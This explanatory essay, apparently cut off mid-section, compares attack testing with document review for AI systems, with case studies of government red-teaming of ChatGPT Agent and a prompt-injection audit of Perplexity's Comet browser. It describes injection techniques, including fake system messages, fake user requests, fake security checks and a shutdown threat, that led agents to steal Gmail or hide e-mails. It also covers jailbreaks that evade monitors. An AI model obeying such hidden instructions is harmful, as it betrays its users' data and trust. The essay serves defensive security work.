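# Assessing the Security of AI Systems: Attack Testing and Document Review

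## What attack testing and document review are

In a security assessment, an evaluator tries to find out how well a system meets stated security objectives, such as that strangers cannot read customer records or that no payment leaves the company without a manager's approval. Organisations have assessed ordinary computer networks this way for decades and now also assess AI systems, especially products built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text). The evaluator can attack the running system and observe what happens, or read documents about the system to look for weaknesses.

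Attack testing means giving a running system hostile inputs, or attacking the software around it, to see whether its protections fail. Practitioners usually call it red teaming or penetration testing. Document review means looking for weaknesses in architecture descriptions, policies, risk reports, earlier test results and similar documents, without running the system.

Attack testing gets most of the public attention. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s. In AI, the practice became widely known in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models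 misbehave, for example by revealing a (fake) credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that typing clever prompts is more like stress testing than breaking in. A definition limited to prompts leaves out attackers who steal the model itself or the data it can access.

### Testing, examination and interviewing

The standard account of the two methods predates these models. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115, divides assessment into testing, examination and interviewing. Testing means exercising a system under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination means inspecting, studying or analysing something to understand it or obtain evidence. Interviewing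 means talking to people in the organisation to clarify a point or learn where the evidence is.

Scarfone and colleagues wrote for US federal agencies with server rooms and firewalls, and some of their advice, such as dialling blocks of telephone numbers to find forgotten modems, is now dated. Their comparison of testing with examination has held up better. They write that testing can give a more accurate picture of an organisation's security, but that it is intrusive, since any direct contact with a live system may bring that system down. Testing is also narrow because testers have limited resources, especially time. A real attacker can take as long as necessary and is willing to use methods that break things, which organisations usually tell their own testers to avoid. They conclude that testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

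Examination has almost no effect on the system, but it also has a limit. They write that document review ensures only that guidance for the security controls exists, not that anyone has implemented the controls properly. They advise combining techniques.

In the 2008 guide, "examination" covers not only documents but also firewall rules, configuration files and logs, which are parts or traces of the system itself. Someone who reads a policy that the firewall closes all needless ports still doesn't know whether it does, but could find a needless open port by reading the firewall's rules. Much of examination's advantage on configuration comes from opening the actual files, so an outsider who has only an AI company's published reports does not have that advantage.

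### Agents and prompt injection

Of all AI systems, agents worry security specialists most. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an e-mail account or a command line. An attacker who fools a chatbot can make it produce bad text, but a fooled agent may also send a message, change a file or spend money.

The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an account of a public attack competition with 41 scenarios, gives a simple example. An assistant is summarising a user's e-mail, which includes a fake marketing e-mail containing an instruction to mark the message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the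 assistant follows the instruction, and the user misses the deadline because the summary looks normal.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to give orders, but any order it contains reaches the model in the same stretch of text as the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside that text. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. In December 2025, Mitchell's *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* reported the agency's warning that developers were drawing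 the wrong parallel between this attack and prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency thinks that developers may never fully get rid of prompt injection and should work on limiting the damage.

A hostile user can type malicious instructions into the chat. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) calls this direct prompt injection, and calls the use of hidden instructions indirect prompt injection. Indirect injection requires less of the attacker, who needs no access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, e-mails, documents, database records and responses from online services as places where an attacker can put the instructions. An agent consults many such sources, often with nobody watching each step. Once the agent has read the instructions,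 they can affect which tool it picks, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the response.

### What a reviewer reads

For a conventional network, Scarfone and colleagues list these documents for review: security policies, architectures and requirements, operating procedures, security plans, agreements about connections to other systems, and incident response plans. AI systems have additional documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer trained and deployed a system, including its methods, code, data and internal evaluations. In practice, a reviewer might hope for the following.

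| Document | What a careful reader can find in it |
|---|---|
| Architecture description | Trust boundaries (points where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust); the tools an agent can use, and with whose permissions; missing approval steps |
| Threat model (a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and by which routes) | Attackers and routes that the developers never considered |
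| System card (a developer's published account of a model, its tests and its safeguards) | The attacks that the developer tried, the results, and weaknesses that the developer admits |
| Security policies and operating procedures | Outdated or missing rules; duties that belong to nobody |
| Risk report (a developer's case that the remaining danger is acceptable) | Assumptions that carry the argument; conclusions that go beyond the evidence |
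| Earlier test results | The version under test; the testers' time and access; old findings that nobody has fixed |
| Records of training data | Where the data came from, and who could have altered it |
| Incident response plan | Who decides in an emergency, and who can switch the system off |

Most of the reviewer's work is comparing these documents with each other. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every payment, but the architecture description shows an agent with a payment tool and no approval step. The reviewer has found a serious problem without using the system, and a tester who was busy testing the e-mail tool would have missed it.

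Earlier test results need the most care, because a number in a report still looks like a measurement after it has lost its context. InjecAgent, for example, is an early set of standard prompt injection tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites it for the finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was vulnerable 24–47% of the time. *A Systematic Survey* cites it together with a second benchmark for attack success rates (the share of attempts that reach their stated goal) above 60%. Both summaries may be fair, but a reviewer who has only the summaries cannot tell which models, tools and attack texts produced either figure, and neither figure is much evidence about a different product with a newer model.

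Document review also makes the attacks better. The 2008 guide gives the example of a password policy, where testers who know the minimum length can set their password-cracking tools accordingly. When testing an agent, they can use a list of every source it reads to decide where to put the hidden instructions.

### What a tester attacks

Attack testing can target other parts of an AI system as well as the model. OWASP, an open community for software security, divides an agent into layers in its AI Exchange guidance, *AI security testing*, and asks testers to record which layers they reached.

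Testers attack the model itself by trying to make it reveal confidential data, pursue someone else's goal, or produce output its developer forbids. They use both single messages and long conversations, because a model that refuses in the first exchange may comply by the tenth.

A safeguard is any measure for stopping an attack or misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs or asking the user for approval. Testers reword an attack, encode it or change its formatting until it gets past a filter. The OWASP AI Exchange advises them to use the same interface as the real product, because testing the model directly bypasses the filters. A person who approves actions is also a safeguard, and testers can try to wear that person down with false urgency or a long series of requests.

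The advice for testing tools is to bypass the model and send improper requests directly to the software that controls access. If that software blocks access to another customer's file, the protection holds whatever the model does. But if the only protection is an instruction telling the model not to open such files, nothing enforces the rule once an injection succeeds.

Finally, an AI product runs on ordinary software, with servers, stored passwords, logs and links to other programs, all of which can have ordinary bugs. When several agents work together, attackers can also target the messages between them. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teamers focus nearly all their effort on the model and neglect this wider system, along with earlier decisions about design and data. The complaint is fair, but testers can't always choose what to attack, since a customer who rents access to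 a model can attack little else.

How much testers can do depends on their access. Testers with black-box access see only what an outside user sees, while those with white-box access have inside knowledge, such as design documents, code or the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does). In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) makes the same distinction based on what the attacker knows, with a range of "gray-box" cases in between. It says the reason to study white-box attacks is that they show how a system fares against the worst case.

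Researchers disagree less about access than their papers' titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues argue that auditors should have more than this minimum, because white-box access permits stronger attacks and documents help auditors aim them. A good white-box test therefore already includes a fair amount of document review.

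### Static scanning

Static scanning automatically inspects a system's own files (its code, configuration and instructions) without running them. It falls between attack testing and document review, because a scanner examines the implementation itself, whereas a document reviewer reads a description of it. If the manual describes an agent as unable to delete files but the configuration allows it to, a scanner can detect the permission, which a reader of the manual would miss. Because scanning does not run the agent, it does not show what the agent would do with that permission.

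Scarfone and colleagues found that, for software an organisation has written for itself, analysing the source code directly is more efficient than attacking the finished program. They noted that this analysis misses faults in the connections between components and faults that arise only when someone builds or installs the software. Tools that look for known patterns also raise many false alarms, overlook many real problems, and may rate several flaws as minor when an attacker could combine them into a serious attack.

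Agents are harder to scan because some of their files contain instructions in plain English. A scanner can flag a suspicious sentence, but whether a given model would obey it depends on the model. The scanner can't determine this from the weights either, because they are a vast table of numbers with no entry it could match to a behavior such as obeying strangers' e-mails.

### What a result proves

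The great strength of attack testing is that a successful attack shows that a weakness exists, whatever policies are in place. Scarfone and colleagues note that a scanner reports a possible vulnerability and an exploit confirms it. However, the testers may have used a different version or different permissions from those of the real product, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends that both match. It also recommends checking first that each control works in normal use, because otherwise testers cannot tell a safeguard that failed under attack from one that never worked.

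A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. It shows only that this attacker, with these ideas and this much time and access, failed. Another attacker might succeed in an afternoon. Repeated failures justify some confidence against attacks of the same kind, but they give no evidence about kinds that nobody tried. For this reason, the OWASP AI Exchange wants testers to list what they left untested as a finding in its own right. CSET likewise notes that a model that "has been red-teamed", a phrase companies like to use, is not necessarily safe and secure.

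Documents record what somebody intended or claimed. A claim of strength, such as "our filter blocks malicious content", is weak evidence by itself, because the author may be mistaken or trying to sell something, or the document may be out of date. An admission of weakness is better evidence, since a developer has little reason to invent one. A contradiction between two documents is also better evidence, because at least one of them must be wrong.

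When a document doesn't mention a control, the reviewer can't tell from the document alone whether the control exists. For example, if an AI company's security policy doesn't say who may copy the model's weights, there may be no rule, the rule may be in another document that the reviewer never received, or the company may have removed it before publication to avoid helping thieves. A reviewer who reports that no control exists has gone too far, and one who assumes that a sensible company must have one has gone even further. The honest course is to ask the company in an interview.

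### Why reading tells less about a model

A reviewer of ordinary software can compare the specification, which sets out what the program should do, with the code, which determines what it does. Developers can also specify how they want a language model to behave, but a reviewer can't establish from the specification or the code how it will behave. The same input can produce a refusal one day and compliance the next, so the OWASP AI Exchange has testers run each attack several times and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail.

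In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa think that people make too much of this difference, arguing that ordinary software is unpredictable too. In 1986 a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, killed several patients because of a "race condition", an error in which operations happen in the wrong order, often unpredictably. A flaw in the popular web server NGINX, revealed in 2021, could let an attacker take over the whole machine by changing a byte or so of input. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can establish interesting properties of every possible program in advance. They conclude that AI testing should be part of ordinary software testing.

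This seems right as an argument about testing, but it doesn't show that reading is enough. A race condition is in the code, however hard it is to find, and engineers who find it can point to it and change it. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but an engineer can still prove something useful about one program. Nobody can point to the place in a language model that determines what it will do with the fake marketing e-mail. NIST notes that widely used machine learning methods have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes give, so developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. A system card's statement that training has made a model resistant to prompt injection is therefore only as reliable as the tests that support it.

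This weakness concerns the model. The permissions, approval steps and network connections around it are ordinary software, so document review is still as useful for them as it was before. If an agent has no route to a bank account, no injection will make it pay anyone, and a reviewer can establish that from an accurate architecture description.

### What outsiders can barely test

For some matters, such as key handling, documents replace attack testing as the main evidence. An agent holds digital keys that open mailboxes and databases. A tester may well find a leaked key, but cannot see from outside how many employees have copies or whether anyone replaces the keys when one of those employees leaves.

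The provenance of training data is even harder to establish by testing. NIST describes attacks in which someone plants a pattern in the data so that the model misbehaves only when that pattern appears in its input. Testers who do not know the pattern could question the model for months and see nothing odd. Records of where the data came from show which parts came from sources that a stranger could edit, though they do not prove that the data is clean.

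Incident plans are a partial exception. Scarfone and colleagues describe covert tests, in which senior managers approve an attack without the technical staff's knowledge to see how the staff react. Such tests are slow and costly, and each one covers only one emergency. Reading the plan and then asking the night shift is an easier way to learn whether someone on that shift has the authority to switch the agent off and knows it.

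## ChatGPT Agent: government testers attack a released product

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, describes an agent that carries out a user's task with a browser on a remote computer, a command line and, if the user connects them, accounts such as Google Drive. Because the agent can work on websites where the user has logged in, anyone who takes control of it can act there as the user.

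That summer, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make it help with biological weapons. Most of what the public knows about both efforts comes from a blog post by the developer, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025).

### Two flaws that looked harmless

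CAISI had access to the agent before its release, which according to OpenAI helped the team understand the system's architecture. The team then attacked the released product that paying customers were using and found two new vulnerabilities in its software. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

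At first CAISI thought security measures in the product's design made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then found a way around those measures by combining the flaws with prompt injection, which OpenAI's post calls "AI agent hijacking". The combined attack got past several of the product's AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI has also studied agent hijacking in separate tests, which NIST has described.

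An attack that fails half the time is still serious. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would have a seven-in-eight chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough, since OpenAI does not say how many attempts CAISI made or why some failed. But an attacker who hides instructions on a web page can leave them there for every agent that visits.

### Why the first judgement was wrong

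OpenAI has not published which measures made the flaws look harmless, so any explanation is partly inference. The most likely one is that the design stopped outsiders, but not the agent, from reaching the flaws.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a fault in the agent's remote computer lets anyone who can run commands there take it over. Strangers can't run commands there directly, but the agent does so as part of its job, and it also reads web pages that strangers write. A stranger could therefore exploit the fault by hiding instructions in a web page and getting the agent to follow them. Someone reasoning from the design would be right that strangers have no direct access, but would wrongly call the fault unexploitable because they overlooked that outsiders can steer the agent.

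Some of the protections also relied on AI models, and no design document shows how often an AI monitor misses an attack. So "unexploitable" is too strong a word for any flaw when such a monitor is the only protection against it.

CAISI's team had reason to study the design, since knowing the architecture probably helped it find the flaws. Its mistake was to stop attacking and reason about what an attacker could do with them. A less persistent team would have stopped there and reported two minor bugs. The team also needed expertise in both ordinary software security and prompt injection. Specialists in software security alone might have found the flaws and dismissed them, while specialists in prompt injection alone might have hijacked the agent without learning that they could take over the machine.

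CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* wrongly attributed the mistaken judgement to OpenAI's engineers, whereas OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. A reviewer who relied on the article alone would conclude that OpenAI had dismissed a serious warning, when by its own account it fixed the problem almost at once.

### AISI and the biological safeguards

AISI had started earlier, in May 2025, and searched for universal jailbreaks through the release of GPT-5 in August. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to give answers it should refuse, and a universal one keeps working across the many questions that a harmful project requires. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's attack team, contrasts universal jailbreaks with getting a model to say something toxic once.

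OpenAI had several safeguards against biological misuse. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, the monitor, which reasoned about whether an answer was dangerous and could block it. OpenAI also banned users who kept asking for dangerous material.

For its tests, AISI received much more than an ordinary account:

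- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, without some of the usual guardrails
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the text in which it reasons before it reaches a decision

OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards, including account bans, so that AISI could test parts of the system separately. Unlike an ordinary attacker, who learns only that a prompt failed, AISI's testers could read why the monitor had flagged it and revise it, or remove one safeguard to see whether the next would stop the attack.

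In repeated rounds, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it, with meetings roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering in some cases and its policy enforcement in others, and it trained some of its classifiers further.

Some of the most useful findings came from testing the complete product. AISI found faults in its configuration that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal such a fault, because a monitor can't catch content that never reaches it, and a description of the system probably wouldn't reveal it either. OpenAI had written in the system card that its protections covered all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI has not said when AISI found the faults, or whether they were in ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, so they don't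 prove that this statement was false. But they show how such a statement could be false even if every component worked as described.

### The institutes' own accounts

Neither institute has published a comparable account. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is only a few paragraphs long. It credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's notice, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published on 13 September, is just as short, but it confirms that the companies gave AISI in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

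OpenAI is therefore the only source for both the 50% success rate and the one-day repair. The success rate is more credible because OpenAI was admitting a weakness by reporting it, whereas it had an obvious motive to describe the repair favourably. The institutes did refer their readers to OpenAI's post, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought it was badly wrong.

OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. AISI's later public statements are consistent with that, but less reassuring. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Of two models released six months apart, he said the first took about ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at about 40 times. It also warns that a model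 may comply without posing a real danger, because its answers might be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice. AISI doesn't name the two models, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT Agent was one of them.

The team was still succeeding in 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that it had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Hacking and biology are different kinds of misuse, so the times for the two don't show a trend.

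### What a reader of the system card could have known

A careful reader in July 2025 could have learned quite a lot from the system card. OpenAI published these scores for how often the model resisted malicious instructions while using its visual browser, next to those of two versions of Operator, an earlier agent:

| What the attack tried to do | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
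| Make the agent follow irrelevant instructions | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Steal data that the agent first had to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

In the third test, one in three attacks succeeded against the model, and the new agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI noted that these scores measured only the model's behaviour, without the monitors, confirmations and other protections around it. Even so, they were a good reason to expect that a determined attacker would sometimes get an injection through, so CAISI's later success was not very surprising.

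This reader could not have known about the two software flaws. OpenAI listed stolen data, unintended actions and wrong answers as possible consequences of prompt injection, but did not mention that an outsider might take control of the machine. The card named CAISI only as a tester of the biological safeguards. Several unnamed cybersecurity organisations had tested for prompt injection, and OpenAI withheld the details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers. The reason is sensible, but the omission left readers unable to tell whether anyone had looked for a takeover.

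The card also describes attacks on the biological safeguards. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI then either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. Over four rounds of testing, AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven.

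AISI found seven universal attacks and FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence that AISI had the better team, because AISI had inside information and began with an older model and earlier safeguards. Still, a reader who had seen only FAR.AI's result might have concluded that nobody could get through all the layers.

The scores for individual safeguards could mislead in a similar way. On one set of hard biological prompts, the model's training was enough to produce a safe response 88% of the time. On another hard set, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content. Multiplying the two failure rates, 12% and 16%, gives about 2%, but this would be the share of attacks that get past both safeguards only if the failures were unrelated and the two sets were alike. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the particular safeguard under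 test, and can target both weaknesses at once.

Outside readers drew very different conclusions from the card. A day after the launch, VentureBeat described the product as a "fortress". It credited attack testing with improving the browser scores, but compared them only with those of the weaker 4o version of Operator and left out the o3 scores. It also mistakenly attributed FAR.AI's 40 hours and, in one passage, AISI's seven attacks to the sixteen biosafety specialists. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the card's transparency and the amount of outside testing.

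AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more useful for judging the risk. It noted that testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, so it was now unclear how hard it would be to find more. It said the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. Davies's record gives some support to that doubt, which a reviewer reached without prompting the agent. But the card had only a short passage on protecting the model's weights, and AI Lab Watch called a claim to meet OpenAI's own standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

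### Is outside access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, written mainly by Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell, makes the fullest argument that auditors need inside access like AISI's. When it came out in 2024, outside audits of leading commercial models had, as far as the public knew, consisted mostly of sending prompts and reading the answers.

Casper and colleagues first point out that testers can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter and tend to miss unusual failures. Testers who see only the finished product also can't study its parts separately. If a request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the test questions in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

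An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. This makes attacks stronger because the attacker doesn't have to try one prompt change after another. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. With the weights, auditors can also train the model a little more to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can test something else.

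Giving auditors this much access could lead to leaks. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by leading the public to trust a system it shouldn't.

AISI's work supports much of this argument. Its testers could study the monitor apart from the model and read internal policy, and OpenAI says this made their search more efficient. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports the same from its work with the two institutes. Anthropic gave testers its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and the live scores of its classifiers, and found that documents helped them go straight to the areas most worth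 testing "rather than searching blindly". The testers discovered that a false claim of human review could get an attack past an early classifier. Another discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching the single attack would have left the wider weakness in place.

This is evidence for sharing documents, intermediate results and separate components, but not evidence about sharing weights, because OpenAI does not list weights among the things it gave AISI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. The case for white-box access still rests largely on research with open models. The takeover CAISI found is weaker support for Casper and colleagues' argument, because the team found it in the released product and OpenAI mentions no special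 access beyond the early look.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says developers also decide how much access outsiders get, and often limit it to black-box testing. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. CAISI has since renegotiated them and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but more agreements do not necessarily mean deeper access.

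### Flaws that a real attacker might never reach

Testers with inside access may find flaws that real attackers would struggle to find, as OpenAI points out about AISI's work. Real attackers cannot read the monitor's chain of thought or ask OpenAI to suspend its bans. When some safeguards are off, testers are also examining a system that no customer can use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a related reason to value black-box tests, which is that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

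OpenAI reports that AISI thought a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques by the end of the work. Developing one also set off many moderation flags, so usage monitoring would probably catch a malicious user during the attempt, and a ban would eventually follow.

The objection is a good reason not to treat AISI's dozen or more reports as a measure of how likely an attack is, but such flaws are still worth looking for. Inside access shortened AISI's search but did not create the weaknesses. AISI had a few months, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product exists. Once one of them succeeds, others can copy the method. An attacker might also develop a technique on another model, where OpenAI can't see the failed attempts, and use only the finished version on ChatGPT Agent. This is plausible because researchers have transferred attacks from open models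 to GPT-4, although nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of its monitor to practise on.

A lot then depends on whether the bans work. Before the release, OpenAI tested them by sending two days of its testers' traffic through the enforcement process, and its staff reviewed and banned all the testers who had been active. That is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say whether any of the testers tried to avoid detection. AI Lab Watch expected that banned users could open other accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this but gives no results for them.

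Testers with ordinary accounts could settle how reachable a flaw is by seeing how far they get with every safeguard and ban in force. OpenAI did part of this with a public reward programme. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat, with testing from 29 July. The programme covered only those questions, so CAISI's takeover of the user's session would not have qualified.

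## Perplexity's Comet browser: a threat model, then attacks

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Before the launch, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant. The firm's account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, describes its study of the design and how that study led to the attacks. The audit took place in April 2025, and the firm published the account in February 2026.

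Comet looks like an ordinary browser with an assistant in a sidebar. The user can ask the assistant to summarize the page on screen or give it a task, which it carries out by opening pages, clicking and typing. ChatGPT Agent browsed on a remote computer, but Comet is the browser people use every day, so its assistant is logged in to the same sites they are.

### Building the threat model

The firm calls its method TRAIL, for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. As Trail of Bits (2025) describes it, the firm and its client first identify every component in scope. They then place a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or is required to govern, a connection between components. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. Including required controls is important because a map of only the existing ones can't show that one is missing. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*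 (2025) adds that clients must decide which of the resulting tables and diagrams to maintain as the product changes.

The firm divided Comet into two main zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. The user's machine held the browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, which are small files that keep a user logged in to a website. Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones by letting it fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search the browsing history.

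These connections can carry a user's data to a third party. When a user asks for a summary of a page, its text goes from the user's machine to the servers, where the agent reads it. The agent may respond with a command, such as opening another page, which the browser carries out with the user's cookies. The contents of that page then go back to the agent, whose next command may send some of them to a third party. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity, describes the same loop for browser agents in general and notes that a complex task may repeat it hundreds of times.

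The attacker is outside both zones. Encryption and passwords can protect the connection between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, but they don't stop a hostile web page, because its text arrives in legitimate traffic. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that content a company's own service has fetched looks trustworthy even when a stranger wrote it.

The firm has not published the questions it took from the threat model, but its attacks tested whether text on a stranger's page could steer the agent, whether the agent could then fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in, and whether it could send that data to the stranger.

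### From the map to the attacks

Trail of Bits saw from the data paths that an attacker could steal private data from a logged-in session, so it gave all its exploits the same goal. When the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, the agent was to send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Such a theft is worse than most of the undesirable things testers can try to make an assistant do, which are merely embarrassing. The goal is also specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether an attack succeeded.

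The firm found four techniques that worked:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The page contained directions for summarising it, which the agent often followed.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presented its demands as a security check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from machines).
- **Fake system instructions.** The attacker formatted text to look like orders from the assistant's developer.
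- **Fake user requests.** The attacker formatted text to look like a message from the user.

The testers built five exploits from these techniques and found that combining them often helped. In most of the exploits, the page sent the agent to another address on the attacker's site, which redirected it to Gmail. The agent then handled the user's mail as if it were part of the material it had to process. One fake check reported that the content was safe, with 98% confidence, while taking the user's mail. In another exploit, a fake user message authorised the agent to share personal data with the attacker's site, and a second page used that permission.

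The strangest result came from a page that warned the agent it might be shut down for poor performance. The first draft of the warning contained three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. When they restored the mistakes, the attack worked. Nobody could have predicted this from a diagram of trust zones. It should also worry testers, because if they had spelled the warning correctly from the start, they would have recorded a failed attack and perhaps moved on.

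The firm reports that some techniques "often" worked but gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. The audit therefore shows that a web page could steal mail through the April version of Comet, but not how likely such a theft was. CAISI's success rate of about half for its attack on ChatGPT Agent is rough, but it is a better indication of likelihood.

### Five recommendations and Perplexity's response

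Trail of Bits made five recommendations for any company adding AI to a product:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows from the start, with a threat model that covers risks specific to AI.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different rules for each.
3. Attack the system regularly with a library of prompt injection techniques, including deception and attacks in several steps.
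4. Give the agent only the permissions that its core function needs, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor what the AI takes in, as with any other untrusted input.

The second is harder to follow than it sounds, because language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's response to a request for information from NIST and CAISI, explains that developers mark where each passage comes from and train the model to give some sources more authority than others. The model can still get this wrong, which is probably why text that merely looked like a system message could fool Comet.

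In the firm's account, Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". He also says the threat modelling framework now informs Perplexity's continuing tests.

Polley also co-wrote the November 2025 paper *BrowseSafe*, which describes a defence built around a trust boundary. Developers label every tool that might return text written by strangers, including tools that read web pages, e-mails, calendar events and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses a labelled tool, a classifier scans the raw output rather than an AI-written summary, which an injection may already have influenced. If the classifier finds an attack in any part of the output, the system withholds all of it and gives the agent a short explanation instead. A reviewer could check part of this design in a document review by comparing the labels with the full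 list of tools, since the classifier never scans the output of an unlabelled tool.

Labels don't make the classifier accurate, however. It caught 84% of the attacks in Perplexity's own test set and missed about one in six. The Decoder reported a detection rate of 91%, which would mean missing about one in eleven, but that number matches a different figure in the paper, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through. Zhang and colleagues also found that performance dropped most when attackers hid instructions in kinds of places missing from the training data.

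### Brave's discovery after the launch

Perplexity announced Comet in July 2025, according to the reference list of *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). On 25 July, Artem Chaikin, an engineer at Brave, reported a serious vulnerability in it. Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant, so it had a commercial interest in how Comet compared. But it published its findings in enough detail for others to judge them.

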